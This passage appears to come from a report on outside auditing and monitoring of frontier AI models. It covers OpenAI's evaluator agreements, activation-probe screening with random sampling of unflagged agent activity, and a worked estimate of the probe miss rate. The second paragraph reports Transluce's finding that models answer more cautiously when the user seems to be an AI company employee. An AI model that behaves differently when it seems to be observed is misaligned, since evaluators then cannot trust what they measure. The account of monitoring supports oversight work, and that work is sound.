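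OpenAI began a version of this on 16 November, when it signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's work includes analysing model internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo's team of six has four months and will publish two reports, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. A common threshold would also require equal access to competitors' models, which an agreement with one developer doesn't provide.

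The work would be continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model is released about every 110 days. They conclude that audits of models themselves cost more and go out of date faster than audits of a company's security or governance, partly because they require scarce specialists and repeated testing. A shared test set might also have to hide who is asking. Transluce reported in August that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user seems to be, and answer more cautiously when the user seems to be an AI company employee.

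Real traffic could provide a check that doesn't depend on a secret test set. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI screens agents' activity with activation probes, whose cutoffs allow some false alarms to catch more problems. It also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal coding traffic straight to review by another AI model, without using the probes.

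A random sample of this kind lets an auditor estimate how much a probe misses. Suppose reviewers confirm 240 harmful cases among the flagged activity and find 3 in a 5% sample of the unflagged activity. All the unflagged activity would then contain about 60, so the probe catches roughly 240 of 300, or 80%. With only 3 cases in the sample, the true rate could be from about 58% to 95%, and the estimate leaves out any harmful case that the reviewers fail to recognise. A rule could require every developer to take such a sample and publish the counts, whatever cutoff it uses for its own model.
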